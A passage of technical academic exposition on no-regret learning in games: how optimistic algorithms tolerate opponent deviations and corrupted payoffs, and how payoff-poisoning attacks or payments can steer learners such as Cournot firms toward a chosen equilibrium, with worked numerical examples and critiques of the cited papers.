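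If each player's regret over $T$ rounds with $m$ actions is of order $\sqrt{T\log m}$, then with two actions and a million rounds it is about 833, ignoring constants, and the error is about 0.0017.

### Forecasting the other player

Players can do much better if they use the same kind of algorithm and adjust slowly, because each one's next payoffs then resemble its last ones. Optimistic follow-the-regularized-leader (OFTRL) exploits this. In its most common form it uses exponential weights, as EXP3 does, but counts the latest payoffs twice, the second time as a forecast of the next round:

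$$x_{t+1}(a) \propto \exp\Big(\eta\Big(\sum_{s\le t} g_s(a) + g_t(a)\Big)\Big), \qquad g_t = M y_t.$$

Here η is the learning rate and $g_t(a)$ is what action a would have earned on average in round t. Syrgkanis and colleagues showed in 2015 how useful the following type of bound is in games. Apart from a small constant,

$$R_x \le \frac{\log m_x}{\eta} + \eta\sum_t \|g_t - g_{t-1}\|^2 - \frac{1}{4\eta}\sum_t\|x_{t+1}-x_t\|^2.$$

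A change in payoffs is measured by its largest absolute entry, and a change in strategy by the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities. The middle term is the regret added by wrong forecasts. The last term lowers the bound when the player's own strategy changes. Without forecasts, the middle term could be as large as ηT, and the best choice of η would give the usual $\sqrt{T\log m_x}$ bound.

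If payoffs lie between −1 and 1, the site's payoffs can't change by more than the rival's strategy does. The site's forecast errors therefore cost at most $\eta P_y$, where $P_y$ is the sum of the squared changes in the rival's strategy, and the rival has a credit of $P_y/(4\eta)$. With η = 1/4, the credit is four times the cost, and adding the two players' bounds gives

$$0 \le R_x + R_y \le 4\log(m_xm_y) - \tfrac34(P_x+P_y).$$

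The total movement $P_x + P_y$ is then at most $\tfrac{16}{3}\log(m_xm_y)$, however long the game lasts. Substituting this into the site's regret bound limits the site's regret to a constant, which is about 5 when each player has two actions.

### Why the gain is fragile

That argument depends on the rival's credit, which exists only if the rival follows the algorithm. Suppose the rival instead alternates, posting about A one day and B the next. The site's forecast is then wrong every day. With η = 1/4, the site's expected score is −0.46 on days when the rival posts about B and −0.24 on days when it posts about A. Always checking A would break even, so the site's regret over a million days is about 353,000.

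Syrgkanis and colleagues added a safeguard that tracks how much play varies and, after a threshold, switches the algorithm to a learning rate of order $1/\sqrt T$. At η = 0.001, the alternating rival makes the site lose about 1,500 points. But as Tsuchiya and colleagues point out, an opponent that briefly departs from its algorithm and then returns to it can trigger the switch, and the guarantee falls back to order $\sqrt T$ even though nearly all of the game was predictable.

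### A bound that grows with the deviation

Tsuchiya and colleagues study a "corrupted regime", in which the algorithm suggests a strategy each round and the player may use a different one. A player's deviation D is the total absolute change the player makes to the suggested probabilities over all rounds. Switching entirely from A to B counts as 2, so a deviation of 100 could mean that the rival ignored its algorithm on 50 days.

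They run OFTRL with a learning rate that responds to past forecast errors:

$$\eta_t = \sqrt{\frac{L/2}{L + \sum_{s<t}\|g_s-g_{s-1}\|^2}}, \qquad L = \max\{\log m, 4\}.$$

If payoffs settle, the sum stops growing and the learning rate stops falling. If payoffs keep fluctuating, the learning rate falls like $1/\sqrt t$. Against a rival that alternates for all million days, the site loses about 2,100 points. If the rival alternates for only 50 days, the learning rate is still about 0.1 afterwards, a hundred times higher than it would be with the safeguard. The algorithm doesn't require an advance estimate of how much any player will deviate.

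The resulting bound on the site's regret is of order

$$\sqrt{\log m_x\,\big(\log(m_xm_y) + D_x + D_y\big)} + D_x,$$

and it never exceeds order $\sqrt{T\log m_x} + D_x$. The site's own deviation enters linearly because moving one unit of probability can cost it a full unit of payoff. The rival's deviation only makes the site's payoffs less predictable. It adds order $D_y$ to the squared forecast errors, and the adaptive learning rate turns squared errors totalling V into regret of order $\sqrt{V\log m_x}$. Each algorithm also reacts to the other player's deviations, but because the two regrets can't sum to less than zero, the total movement is still at most of order $\log(m_xm_y) + D_x + D_y$.

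These are the bounds for a million rounds and two actions each, without constants:

| Situation | Bound on the site's regret |
|---|---|
| Both players follow the algorithm | 1 |
| The rival deviates by 100 | 8 |
| The site deviates by 100 | 108 |
| Fallback of order $\sqrt{T\log m}$, site follows the algorithm | 833 |

The proof's constants are large. Including them raises the first two figures to about 440 and somewhat under 600, and the fallback to roughly 11,000. The adaptive bound is still far better than the fallback, but most of it is now a fixed term that doesn't depend on the deviation.

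Tsuchiya and colleagues argue that the linear penalty gives players a reason to follow the algorithm, but the penalty is only an upper bound, which doesn't quite support that claim. A site that noticed the alternation and overrode its algorithm to check the right restaurant would lower its regret.

The square root also helps less with finding an equilibrium than with protecting a single player. The error in the average strategies depends on the sum of the regrets, which includes the deviating player's linear term, so it is of order $(D_x + D_y)/T$ up to logarithms. For a deviation of 100, the two bounds sum to about 117, which gives an error of about 0.0001. For a deviation of 100,000, the linear term is so large that the adaptive learning rate hardly improves the equilibrium guarantee.

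### False payoff figures

An attacker can also falsify the payoffs a player sees without changing anyone's strategy. Let $C_x$ be the corruption budget for the site's payoffs, defined as the sum over rounds of the largest change to any action's payoff. Both players' budgets are added to the deviations under the square root in the regret bound. As in the bandit problem, whether $C_x$ also appears outside the square root depends on which payoffs the site uses to measure regret. Its regret rises by order $C_x$ on the true payoffs, but only by order $\sqrt{C_x\log m_x}$ on the observed ones. Tsuchiya and colleagues recommend using true payoffs when a faulty communication channel distorts the figures, and observed payoffs when the game itself has changed.

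The rival's regret on true payoffs rises only with the square root of $C_x$. False figures may still change the rival's behaviour. Regret takes the other player's moves as given, so a player can have almost no regret even in a game that someone has steered to a different outcome.

Tsuchiya and colleagues also prove that no learning algorithm can improve on these rates in general, apart from logarithmic factors in the case of opponents' deviations:

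- **False figures.** If every true payoff is zero, the observed payoffs consist entirely of corruption. An adversary can spend its budget on making them unpredictable, so regret on observed payoffs is at least of order $\sqrt{C_x\log m_x}$.
- **A player's own deviation.** If one action pays 0 and all the others pay 1, forcing the player onto the bad action costs order $D_x$.
- **The opponent's deviation.** At least one player must have regret of order $\sqrt D$, even when regret is computed from the strategies the algorithms suggested.

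The last proof uses a game in which the site's payoffs are

$$M = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0 & -1\\ 0 & 1 & -1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The rival wants the site's payoff to be low, so it should always choose the third column. An adversary can make the rival choose at random between the other two columns in a number of rounds proportional to D, and the site can't predict which row will do better. The rival's algorithm could offset the resulting imbalance by choosing those columns itself, but the rival would lose at least 1 each time.

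### More than two players

With several players, or payoffs that don't sum to zero, low regret no longer leads to a Nash equilibrium. It can lead to a correlated equilibrium, in which a shared signal, such as a traffic light, recommends an action to each player and nobody gains by disobeying. The relevant measure is swap regret, which compares a player's total payoff with what it would have earned by consistently replacing each action with another, such as playing B whenever it had played A. If every player's swap regret is at most R, the record of joint play over T rounds is a correlated equilibrium up to an error of R/T.

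To keep swap regret low, the algorithm runs one copy of OFTRL per action. The copy for action a learns what the player should do instead of a. Together, these replacements define a Markov chain, and the player uses its stationary distribution as a strategy, which the replacements leave unchanged. Swap regret is never negative because the possible replacements include keeping every action as it is. The proof can use this fact where the earlier proof used the zero-sum structure.

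For n players with m actions each, and a total deviation of S over all players, Tsuchiya and colleagues bound player i's swap regret by order

$$nm^{5/2}\log T + \min\Big\{\sqrt{S\,(nm^2+m^{5/2})\log T},\; m\sqrt{T\log T}\Big\} + D_i.$$

With two players, two actions and a million rounds, the first term is about 156. A total deviation of 100 adds about 137 through the square root, compared with about 7,400 for the fallback. With ten players and ten actions over the same number of rounds, the first term is about 44,000. An older algorithm by Chen and Peng has a bound of order $\sqrt{mT\log m}$, which is about 4,800 in this larger game. Leaving out constants, the newer bound becomes smaller than the older one only after about 150 million rounds.

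### Convergence of the strategies themselves

The equilibrium results above concern averages over the whole game. A site that always checked A for the first half of the game and always checked B for the second would match the equilibrium strategy on average without ever playing it. *Pointwise Convergence in Games with Conflicting Interest* (Zhou, Dong and Wang, 2025) studies the strategies players use in each round of a game. The games it covers include two-player zero-sum games and harmonic games, in which a player's move towards any action gives someone else a reason to move away.

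Under optimistic mirror descent, a close relative of OFTRL, the players' strategies provably approach the set of Nash equilibria even if players deviate, as long as each player's total deviation over an infinite game is finite. If the equilibria are points at least some fixed distance apart, play converges to one of them. The same results have been stated for OFTRL.

The reason is again a limit on total movement. A suitably weighted sum of the players' regrets is never negative in these games, so the squared movements add up to at most B, which grows linearly with the total deviation. At least one of the first T rounds therefore has squared movement of at most B/T. When players barely move, they have little to gain from changing strategy, so the strategies in that round are within order $\sqrt{B/T}$ of an equilibrium, plus whatever deviation occurs in the round itself. Reaching an error of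 ε takes order $B/\varepsilon^2$ rounds.

The theorem requires a player's total deviation to stay finite, so it doesn't apply even to a player who deviates by 1/t in round t. That total is only about 14 after a million rounds, but it keeps growing like log T. The proof also assumes a smooth regulariser, which rules out the exponential weights used above, and it covers deviations in strategy but not false payoff figures. Zhou and colleagues describe their result as the first guarantee of convergence to a Nash equilibrium under finite corruption. That is fair for the strategies themselves, but Tsuchiya and colleagues had already given such a guarantee for average play in two-player zero-sum games.

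### Payoffs of unknown size

The adaptive learning rate assumes that payoffs lie between −1 and 1. If the site counted its score in cents instead of euros, the same rule would react a hundred times as strongly to the same events. *Scale-Invariant Fast Convergence in Games* (Tsuchiya, Luo and Ito, 2026) removes this assumption for zero-sum games. Its learning rate divides by the accumulated changes in both players' payoffs and leaves out the constant L. Multiplying every payoff by 100 then divides the learning rate by 100, and the strategies stay the same. Without deviations, regret is of order log m times the range of the payoffs. Opponents' deviations still enter the regret bound only under a square root.

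In the main version, each player's learning rate depends on how much the other's payoffs have varied, so a false payoff shown to the rival also changes the site's learning rate. The paper includes a version in which players don't share this information. The version for more than two players isn't robust to false payoffs. Making it robust would require a separate learning rate for each copy of OFTRL, which is hard to set when the size of the payoffs is unknown.

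### When players see only their own payoffs

These guarantees all assume that a player sees the expected payoff of every action, averaged over the other players' random choices. The site would have to learn how likely the rival was to target each restaurant, as well as which one it targeted. A bandit learner sees only one payoff, for the action it chose.

OFTRL's advantage depends on accurate forecasts. If the site estimates payoffs by importance weighting, its estimates keep jumping between zero and a scaled-up payoff, even when the rival's strategy never changes. The accumulated forecast error then grows in proportion to $T$, the adaptive learning rate falls like $1/\sqrt T$, and the advantage disappears.

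No algorithm can guarantee regret below order $\sqrt T$ with bandit feedback in every zero-sum game, but it is possible in some games. *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Learning Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback* (Ito, Luo and colleagues, 2025) shows that when both players run Tsallis-INF, each one's regret is of order $c_1\log T + \sqrt{c_2T}$, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on the game. If the game has an equilibrium in which neither player randomises, $c_2$ is zero and regret is of order $\log T$. This would happen if fakes about A did so much more harm than fakes about B that the rival always targeted A and the site always checked A. In the original game both players have to randomise, and the $\sqrt T$ term remains.

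The proof adapts the self-bounding argument for a single learner. Let $i^*$ and $j^*$ be the two equilibrium actions, and let an action's gap be what a player loses by using it while the other plays its equilibrium action. Measuring both regrets against the equilibrium actions and adding them gives, on average,

$$R_x + R_y \ge \sum_t\Big(\sum_{i\ne i^*}\Delta_i\,x_t(i) + \sum_{j\ne j^*}\Delta'_j\,y_t(j)\Big).$$

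This equals the lower bound for a bandit problem with fixed gaps, even though each player's payoffs keep changing as the other learns. In such games, the strategies themselves also converge to the equilibrium.

If the opponent departs even slightly from Tsallis-INF, the guarantee is of order $\sqrt T$. *Adversarial Learning in Games with Bandit Feedback* (Ito, Luo and colleagues, 2026) obtains logarithmic bounds against an arbitrary opponent by lowering the benchmark to the best payoff that a player who never randomises could guarantee if it knew the game.

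When the game has a strict equilibrium without randomisation, each departure by the opponent gives a learner playing its equilibrium action at least some amount d above the benchmark. After n departures this gain is at least nd, while the learner's regret has risen only by order $\sqrt{n\log T/\Delta}$ with two actions. The rise in regret exceeds the gain by at most order $\log T/(\Delta d)$ for any n, so the opponent's departures cannot push the learner far below the benchmark.

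In the review-checking game, the benchmark isn't useful because even a site that lost every day would meet it. A site that never randomises can guarantee only −1, since a rival that predicts its choice will always target the other restaurant.

Both bandit papers allow noisy payoffs but assume the noise averages to zero for each pair of actions. They cover opponents who depart from the algorithm, but not an attacker who subtracts 0.2 from the site's score whenever the site checks A.

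## How corrupting one player's payoffs moves the equilibrium

In the market with two firms, an attacker who falsifies only firm 1's profit figures can move both firms to a different equilibrium. Yao, Cheng and colleagues (2025) proved in *Single-Agent Poisoning Attacks Suffice to Ruin Multi-Agent Learning* that this works in a broad class of games, against any learning algorithms that would otherwise find the equilibrium at a certain speed. The total falsification grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, because the attacker needs to change the figures less as the players' choices settle.

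### Strongly monotone games

Let x be the list of all players' actions, and let $v_i(x)$ be the slope of player i's payoff in its own action. A game is strongly monotone if there is some β > 0 such that, for any two lists x and x′,

$$\sum_i (x'_i - x_i)\,\big(v_i(x') - v_i(x)\big) \le -\beta\,\|x'-x\|^2.$$

For the two firms, the left-hand side is the expression $-(a^2+b^2+(a+b)^2)$ from the background, so β is 1. (The appendix by Yao and colleagues gives 2, but the inequality then fails when one firm expands by as much as the other contracts.)

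The condition rules out a second equilibrium. At an equilibrium x, no player can gain by moving towards another action, so $(x'_i - x_i)\,v_i(x) \le 0$ for every player. If x′ were also an equilibrium, then $(x'_i - x_i)\,v_i(x') \ge 0$. Subtracting the first inequality from the second and summing over the players shows that the left-hand side of the definition is at least zero, which is possible only if x and x′ are the same.

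Yao and colleagues require last-iterate convergence, in which the actions themselves, and not just their averages, approach the equilibrium $x^*$. They measure its speed with two numbers, α and p:

$$E\,\|x_t - x^*\|^p \le C^p\,t^{-p\alpha}.$$

Here C is a constant, and the typical distance from equilibrium in round t is about $t^{-\alpha}$. With p = 2 and α = 1/4, the mean squared distance falls like $1/\sqrt t$.

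Each firm sees only its own profit, so it has to estimate the slope by experiment. A firm that plans to produce x can toss a coin and produce x + r or x − r instead. It divides the resulting profit by r and gives it a plus sign if it produced more and a minus sign if it produced less. On average this equals

$$\frac{u(x+r) - u(x-r)}{2r},$$

which is close to the slope when r is small. The firm then adjusts its planned output in that direction.

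Yao and colleagues study two algorithms of this kind. Bravo, Leslie and Mertikopoulos proposed MAMD in 2018, with α = 1/6. MD-SCB, from *Doubly Optimal No-Regret Online Learning in Strongly Monotone Games with Bandit Feedback* (2021), is faster, with α = 1/4, the best possible rate for p = 2. It adapts the size of its experiments to the shape of the action set.

### Shifting firm 1's profits by 0.1

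Suppose firm 1 produces $x_1$ and the attacker reports roughly the profit it would have earned by producing $x_1 + 0.1$. The output that looks best to firm 1 is then 0.1 lower than the output that really is best. Firm 2 still receives accurate figures. The two firms settle where

$$x_1 = \frac{1-x_2}{2} - 0.1, \qquad x_2 = \frac{1-x_1}{2}.$$

Substituting the second equation into the first gives $x_1 = 0.15 + x_1/4$, so $x_1 = 0.2$ and $x_2 = 0.4$.

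| | Honest figures | Firm 1's figures falsified |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1's output | 0.333 | 0.2 |
| Firm 2's output | 0.333 | 0.4 |
| Price | 0.333 | 0.4 |
| Firm 1's true profit | 0.111 | 0.08 |
| Firm 2's profit | 0.111 | 0.16 |

Firm 1 cuts its output by more than 0.1 because firm 2 reacts. If the firms took turns responding, firm 1 would first cut its output to 0.233, firm 2 would expand to 0.383, firm 1 would cut further to 0.208, and so on.

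Because firm 2's figures are accurate, its output must be its true best response to firm 1's wherever the market settles. The attacker therefore can't make both firms produce 1/4, which maximises their combined profit, unless it falsifies both firms' figures. Each firm's true best response to 1/4 is 3/8, so lowering each firm's apparent best response by 1/8 would be enough.

The firm that receives the false figures can earn more because of them. With a shift of −1/8, firm 1 overproduces at 1/2, firm 2 cuts its output to 1/4, and firm 1 earns 1/8 instead of 1/9. This is the Stackelberg outcome, which normally arises when one firm can commit to its output before the other chooses. Firm 1's owner could therefore profit from deceiving the firm's own learning algorithm.

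### Why the falsification fades

Reporting exactly the profit at $x_1 + 0.1$ would be expensive. At the new equilibrium, firm 1 would see 0.09 instead of 0.08 in every round, and over a million rounds the changes would add up to 10,000. Yao and colleagues avoid this with a correction term. Writing b for firm 1's true best response to $x_2$ and δ for the shift, the attacker reports

$$\tilde u_1(x_1,x_2) = u_1(x_1+\delta,\,x_2) - \big[u_1(b,x_2) - u_1(b-\delta,\,x_2)\big].$$

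The bracket is what firm 1 would lose by producing δ less than its best output. It doesn't depend on $x_1$, so it leaves the slope unchanged and firm 1 still learns to produce b − δ. In this market the bracket is always $\delta^2$, or 0.01, and the difference between the reported and true profits simplifies to

$$\tilde u_1 - u_1 = -2\delta\,\big(x_1 - (b-\delta)\big).$$

This is zero when firm 1 produces b − δ. If firm 2 produces 0.4, firm 1 sees these figures:

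| Firm 1's output | True profit | Reported profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

Firm 1 would earn the most by producing 0.3, but the attacker underreports its profit whenever it does. When Firm 1 produces 0.2, the attacker's target, it sees its true profit. As in the bandit attacks, the attacker steers the victim by corrupting feedback only when the victim departs from the target, but here the actions are continuous.

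The attacker has to be strong because the change depends on what firm 1 actually produced. A weak adversary would have to prepare a false profit for every possible output in every round, so its budget would grow in proportion to T. The same distinction explains why the attack does not contradict the regret bounds of Tsuchiya and colleagues for false payoff figures. Firm 1 loses 0.01 per round compared with its best response, so its true regret is proportional to T even though the changes it sees are not. But their bounds count the largest change to any action's payoff, which does not shrink over time here.

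### How far the equilibrium moves

The attack works only if the altered game still leads the players to a single equilibrium. In the two-firm market, an example of Cournot competition, a shift of δ lowers firm 1's slope by 2δ everywhere, so differences between slopes stay the same and the game remains strongly monotone. In other games, the shift may change the slope by different amounts in different places. Yao and colleagues limit this variation with a smoothness constant L and prove that any shift smaller than β/L still leads the players to a single equilibrium. L is zero for Cournot markets like this one, so the condition allows a shift of any size.

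They then bound the distance between the old equilibrium $x^*$ and the new one $\tilde x$:

$$\|\tilde x - x^*\| \ge \frac{\beta\,\|\delta\|}{\rho},$$

where ρ is the largest norm, between the two equilibria, of the matrix that records how each player's slope responds to each player's action. For the two firms ρ is 3, so the bound is 0.033. The actual distance is 0.149.

The bound shrinks as the number of players n grows, like 1/n in a Cournot market and like $n^{-5/2}$ in a Tullock contest, where each player's chance of a prize is proportional to its share of the total effort. But solving the Cournot equations directly shows that, as long as the outputs stay within their permitted range, the victim's output moves by 2nδ/(n + 1) and every other firm's by 2δ/(n + 1) in the opposite direction. As n grows, the victim's move therefore increases towards 2δ even though the bound shrinks, and only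 the other firms' individual moves get smaller.

### The cost of the attack

If payoffs change smoothly, the falsification in any round is at most a constant times the distance between the players' current actions and the new equilibrium. For the two firms, the constant is about 0.22. The players converge to the new equilibrium at the same rate α as in an unaltered game, so the falsification shrinks too.

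Yao and colleagues turn this into a bound by treating unusually bad rounds separately. With high probability the distance in round t is below some threshold, and the falsification is then small. In the remaining cases they assume the largest possible change. A lower threshold makes the typical rounds cheaper but the exceptions more common. The two contributions balance at order $t^{-p\alpha/(p+1)}$, and adding up over the rounds gives an expected total of order

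$$T^{\,1-\frac{p\alpha}{p+1}}.$$

(Their first remark after the theorem prints the denominator as p + α. The proof confirms p + 1. For the faster algorithm the misprint would give $T^{7/9}$ instead of $T^{5/6}$.)

A simpler argument gives a lower exponent. For p ≥ 1, the average distance is at most the p-th root of the average p-th power of the distance, which is $C\,t^{-\alpha}$. The average falsification is therefore also of order $t^{-\alpha}$, with no need to treat bad rounds separately, and the total is of order $T^{1-\alpha}$. These are the two bounds without constants, with the value for a million rounds in brackets:

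| Algorithm | α | Bound by Yao and colleagues | Simpler bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAMD | 1/6 | $T^{8/9}$ (215,000) | $T^{5/6}$ (100,000) |
| MD-SCB | 1/4 | $T^{5/6}$ (100,000) | $T^{3/4}$ (32,000) |

Under either bound, the faster algorithm is cheaper to attack because it settles at the false equilibrium sooner.

### Slower learning and greater tolerance

Yao and colleagues also ask how much corruption an algorithm can withstand from any attacker, including one that falsifies several players' payoffs. They let MD-SCB's learning rate fall like $t^{-\phi}$ and assume that the total corruption up to each round t is at most of order $t^\rho$. The mean squared distance from the true equilibrium after T rounds is then at most of order

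$$\max\big\{T^{\phi-1},\; T^{-\phi},\; T^{\rho-(\phi+1)/2}\big\}.$$

The last term is the effect of the corruption. The usual choice, φ = 1/2, makes the first two terms equal and gives the fastest convergence on honest payoffs. A larger φ slows convergence but reduces the last term. These are the consequences for the three settings that Yao and colleagues simulated:

| φ | α | Corruption that leaves the rate unchanged | Corruption that still allows convergence | Typical distance after a million honest rounds |
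|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | up to $T^{0.25}$ | below $T^{0.75}$ | 0.03 |
| 0.7 | 0.15 | up to $T^{0.55}$ | below $T^{0.85}$ | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | up to $T^{0.85}$ | below $T^{0.95}$ | 0.5 |

The distances leave out constants, but they show how much protection against corruption slows convergence. With φ = 0.9, the algorithm tolerates nearly linear corruption but has barely begun to converge after a million rounds. If the designer knows ρ and it is at least 1/4, the best choice is φ = (2/3)(ρ + 1/2), which gives a mean squared distance of order $T^{-2(1-\rho)/3}$. Choosing φ this way requires estimating the attacker's budget in advance, as many bandit defences do.

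The trade-off comes from the size of the experiments, r. Dividing a profit by r also divides any false change in it by r, so small experiments amplify corruption much as importance weighting does in EXP3. To shift the estimated slope by a fixed amount, an attacker has to change the profit in each round by an amount proportional to r. In MD-SCB, r shrinks like $t^{-\alpha}$, so the changes over T rounds add up to order $T^{1-\alpha}$. Faster convergence needs smaller experiments, because a firm can't stay closer to the equilibrium than the distance it moves to test the slope.

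This is the same exponent as in the simpler bound on the corruption an attack needs. By Yao and colleagues' own bounds, MD-SCB tolerates corruption just under $T^{1-\alpha}$, while their attack needs $T^{1-2\alpha/3}$. They list three open problems within this gap: the least corruption an attack can use, the most robust possible algorithm, and whether an attacker gains by seeing the algorithm first. If the simpler bound and their tolerance theorem both hold, the gap closes for p = 2, and MD-SCB is as robust as any equally fast algorithm can be, up to constants and logarithmic factors.

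### The simulations

Yao and colleagues simulated Cournot markets with 10, 50 and 100 firms for more than 17,500 rounds, repeating each setting 20 times. The price is 10 minus 0.05 times total output, each unit costs 1 to make, and a firm can produce up to 50 units. Without corruption, each firm in a market of n firms makes 180/(n + 1) units at equilibrium, or 16.4 when there are ten firms. The attacker shifts one firm's profit function by 10 units.

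The firms' outputs approached the equilibrium without the attack, but under attack their distance from it levelled off. The attack on MD-SCB required the least falsification at α = 0.25 and the most at α = 0.05, as the theory predicts. For MAMD, the attack also required more falsification as α decreased from 0.165 to 0.15 to 0.125.

For ten firms and the slowest version of MD-SCB, the plotted total corruption reaches around 400,000, or about 20 per round, which is more than the 13.4 a firm earns per round at the honest equilibrium. In this market, the false change to the victim's payoff in each round equals the distance between the victim's output and the output the attacker wants. The victim was therefore about 20 units off target on average, out of a possible range of 50. Much of the extra corruption needed to attack a slow learner is needed because its output hasn't settled.

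The direction of the shift is also unclear, since the main text gives it as 10 and an appendix as −10. A shift of 10 would push the victim's output below zero in all three markets, so the output would stop at zero and the falsification would never fade. A shift of −10 would move the equilibrium by 19 or 20 units whatever the number of firms. The paper reports that the equilibrium moves less in larger markets, which fits a shift of 10. It also reports that the attack lowers social welfare, which fits −10 if welfare means the firms' combined profit. Incomplete convergence could explain some of this mismatch.

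### How general the trade-off is

Yao and colleagues conclude that faster algorithms are more vulnerable. Their attack supports this in part, since for every algorithm with a known convergence rate, the faster the players converge, the less falsification is enough to mislead them. But slow algorithms can be vulnerable too, as MAMD is.

MAMD's experiments shrink like $t^{-\phi}$ for some φ between 1/4 and 1/3. If the corruption is of order $T^\rho$, MAMD's mean squared distance from equilibrium is at most of order $\max\{T^{-\phi}, T^{\rho-2\phi}\}$. At the fastest setting, φ = 1/3, convergence is guaranteed only if the corruption is below $T^{2/3}$. Lowering φ slows MAMD and also lowers this threshold. Yao and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that they find no theoretical trade-off between speed and robustness for MAMD when the attacker aims to move the equilibrium. By comparison, MD-SCB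 tolerates corruption below $T^{3/4}$ at its fastest setting, and below $T^{5/6}$ when tuned to be as slow as MAMD.

An attack matches the weak guarantee, so the weakness is not just the result of a loose proof. Suppose an attacker can see whether firm 1's latest experiment was an increase or a decrease. It subtracts 0.2r from the reported profit after an increase and adds 0.2r after a decrease. Dividing by r turns both changes into a reduction of 0.2 in the estimated slope, the same reduction that a shift of 0.1 produces. With r falling like $t^{-1/3}$, the total corruption over T rounds is of order $T^{2/3}$, or about 3,000 for a million rounds if r equals $t^{-1/3}$. MAMD is vulnerable because its experiments are much smaller than its typical distance from equilibrium, so it amplifies false changes without gaining the speed that small experiments allow.

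The simulations test only one attack, which needs more corruption against slower settings. Because that attack doesn't exploit either algorithm's internal state, the results can't establish whether slower settings also resist the best attack.

### Changing every player's payoffs

An attacker who can change everyone's payoffs can reach outcomes that no attack on a single player could. In *Game Redesign in No-regret Game Playing*, Ma, Wu and Zhu (2021) study a designer who knows a game with finitely many actions and can change all the players' losses in every round. The players use bandit algorithms such as EXP3.P, a version of EXP3. The designer picks a target action for each player and makes it strictly dominant, meaning it is best whatever the other players do. The designer leaves the losses unchanged in rounds where everyone plays their target action.

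In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, two prisoners each lose 2 if both stay silent and 4 if both confess. If only one confesses, that one loses 1 and the other loses 5, so confessing is always better for the individual. The designer changes only the losses when exactly one confesses, so that the one who confesses loses 2.5 and the silent one loses 1.5. Silence is now better by at least 0.5 whatever the other prisoner does, so a prisoner with regret of order $\sqrt T$ can confess in only about $\sqrt T$ rounds. Since the designer changes losses only in rounds where someone confesses, the total change to the losses is also of order $\sqrt T$.

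In simulations, both prisoners stayed silent in 85% of 10,000 rounds and 99% of ten million, while the cost per round fell from 0.71 to 0.03. In another test, two farmers sharing a pasture would each graze 12 sheep at equilibrium, but 10 each would maximise their total income. The designer got them to graze 10 each in 41% of 10,000 rounds and 98% of ten million. Changing only one farmer's payoffs couldn't achieve this, because the other farmer's best response to 10 sheep is 13.

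The method has to make the alternatives worse than the target, which is impossible if a player's loss at the target is already the highest possible. The designer then has to reduce that loss slightly, and Ma and colleagues let the reduction shrink over time. Against EXP3.P, the total corruption rises to order $T^{3/4}$, the same order as in Ma and Zhou's attack on a single learner whose target arm sometimes gives no reward.

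### Steering with real payments

Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, consider a mediator who wants to move players from a bad equilibrium to a better one, and who can pay them but can't falsify anything. The only assumption about the players is that each one's regret grows more slowly than T.

The mediator pays each player a small bonus s for playing its part of the target equilibrium, plus compensation if it does so while another player deviates. Playing the target is then better by at least s in every round, so players with regret of order $\sqrt T$ deviate in about $\sqrt T/s$ rounds. The mediator therefore faces the same trade-off as Ma and Zhou's attacker in choosing a reward floor. The best bonus is again of order $T^{-1/4}$, which makes the total payment of order $T^{3/4}$ and the average payment per round of order $T^{-1/4}$.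 No fixed total budget is enough for every T. In a game where two players only need to coordinate, they can stay at the bad equilibrium, respond to the mediator's payments until the money runs out, and still have regret of order $\sqrt T$.

A mediator can use payments to lead players to an existing equilibrium, but keeping them anywhere else is expensive. To hold the two firms at outputs of 0.2 and 0.4, the mediator would have to pay firm 1 at least 0.01 every round, because firm 1 could earn that much more by producing 0.3. Over a million rounds, this comes to 10,000. An attacker who falsifies profits can instead make 0.3 look worse, and has to alter profits only when firm 1 tries that output. The mediator can't do the same because payments can't be negative.

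Steering becomes harder when players make several moves in sequence and the mediator sees only the moves they actually make. No constant limit on the payment per round then works for every game. Zhang and colleagues solve this by letting the largest payment grow like $T^{1/8}$, while the average payment falls like $T^{-1/8}$. The mediator may also have to recommend actions to players to steer them to an equilibrium in which they randomise.

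### Poisoning multi-agent reinforcement learning

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, the players' actions also change the state of the world, which affects their later choices and rewards. *Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2022) studies players who learn from a fixed set of recorded games. The attacker edits the recorded rewards so that a target policy becomes dominant in every game that is statistically compatible with the data. The attacker can find the smallest total change by solving a linear programme, which standard software does efficiently.

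The attacker saves money by treating the players together. In one example, two players each choose action 1 or 2, and these are player 1's rewards:

| | Player 2 chooses 1 | Player 2 chooses 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Player 1 chooses 2 | 2 | 0 |

The game is symmetric, so action 1 is already dominant for both players, and an attacker who wants them to choose it doesn't need to change any rewards. But an attack designed for a single learner would ignore player 2's choices and compare only the average reward for each action. Action 1 gives rewards of 3 or 1, and action 2 gives 2 or 0. If the data contained many more 1s than 3s for action 1, and many more 2s than 0s for action 2, then action 2 would have the higher average and the attacker would change rewards unnecessarily.

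The method also requires every combination of actions to appear in the data, in every state and at every step. If a combination is missing, the attacker has no record of it to edit, and Wu and colleagues prove that some learners will then resist the attack.

*Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Lai, 2023) shows that when players learn online, an attacker may need to change more than their rewards. In some games, an attacker who can change only rewards or only actions cannot force the players into a target policy with sublinear total corruption, even if the attacker knows the whole game and chooses its changes according to the current state. An attacker who can change both can do this against any players with sublinear regret, without knowing the game or their algorithms.

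That attacker has to intercept every player's actions and rewards. The attacker in Yao and colleagues' work needs to alter only one player's payoffs, but must fully know that player's payoff function and see everyone's actions. They suggest learning the payoff function from observed play as future work. *The Deceptive Bandit Problem*, published in October 2026, describes a deceptive player who biases a rival's learning through its own exploration, without falsifying payoffs.

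## How another player's moves can bias honest feedback

A firm can settle on the wrong output even if every profit figure it sees is accurate. Suppose firm 1 learns by varying its output slightly and watching its profit, and attributes any change to its own experiment. If firm 2 knows something about those experiments and times its own output to match, firm 2 causes part of the change. *The Deceptive Bandit Problem* proves that this deception can move the equilibrium and increase the deceiver's profit. Nobody alters the reported profits, so the corruption budget C is zero.

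### Estimating a slope from one payoff

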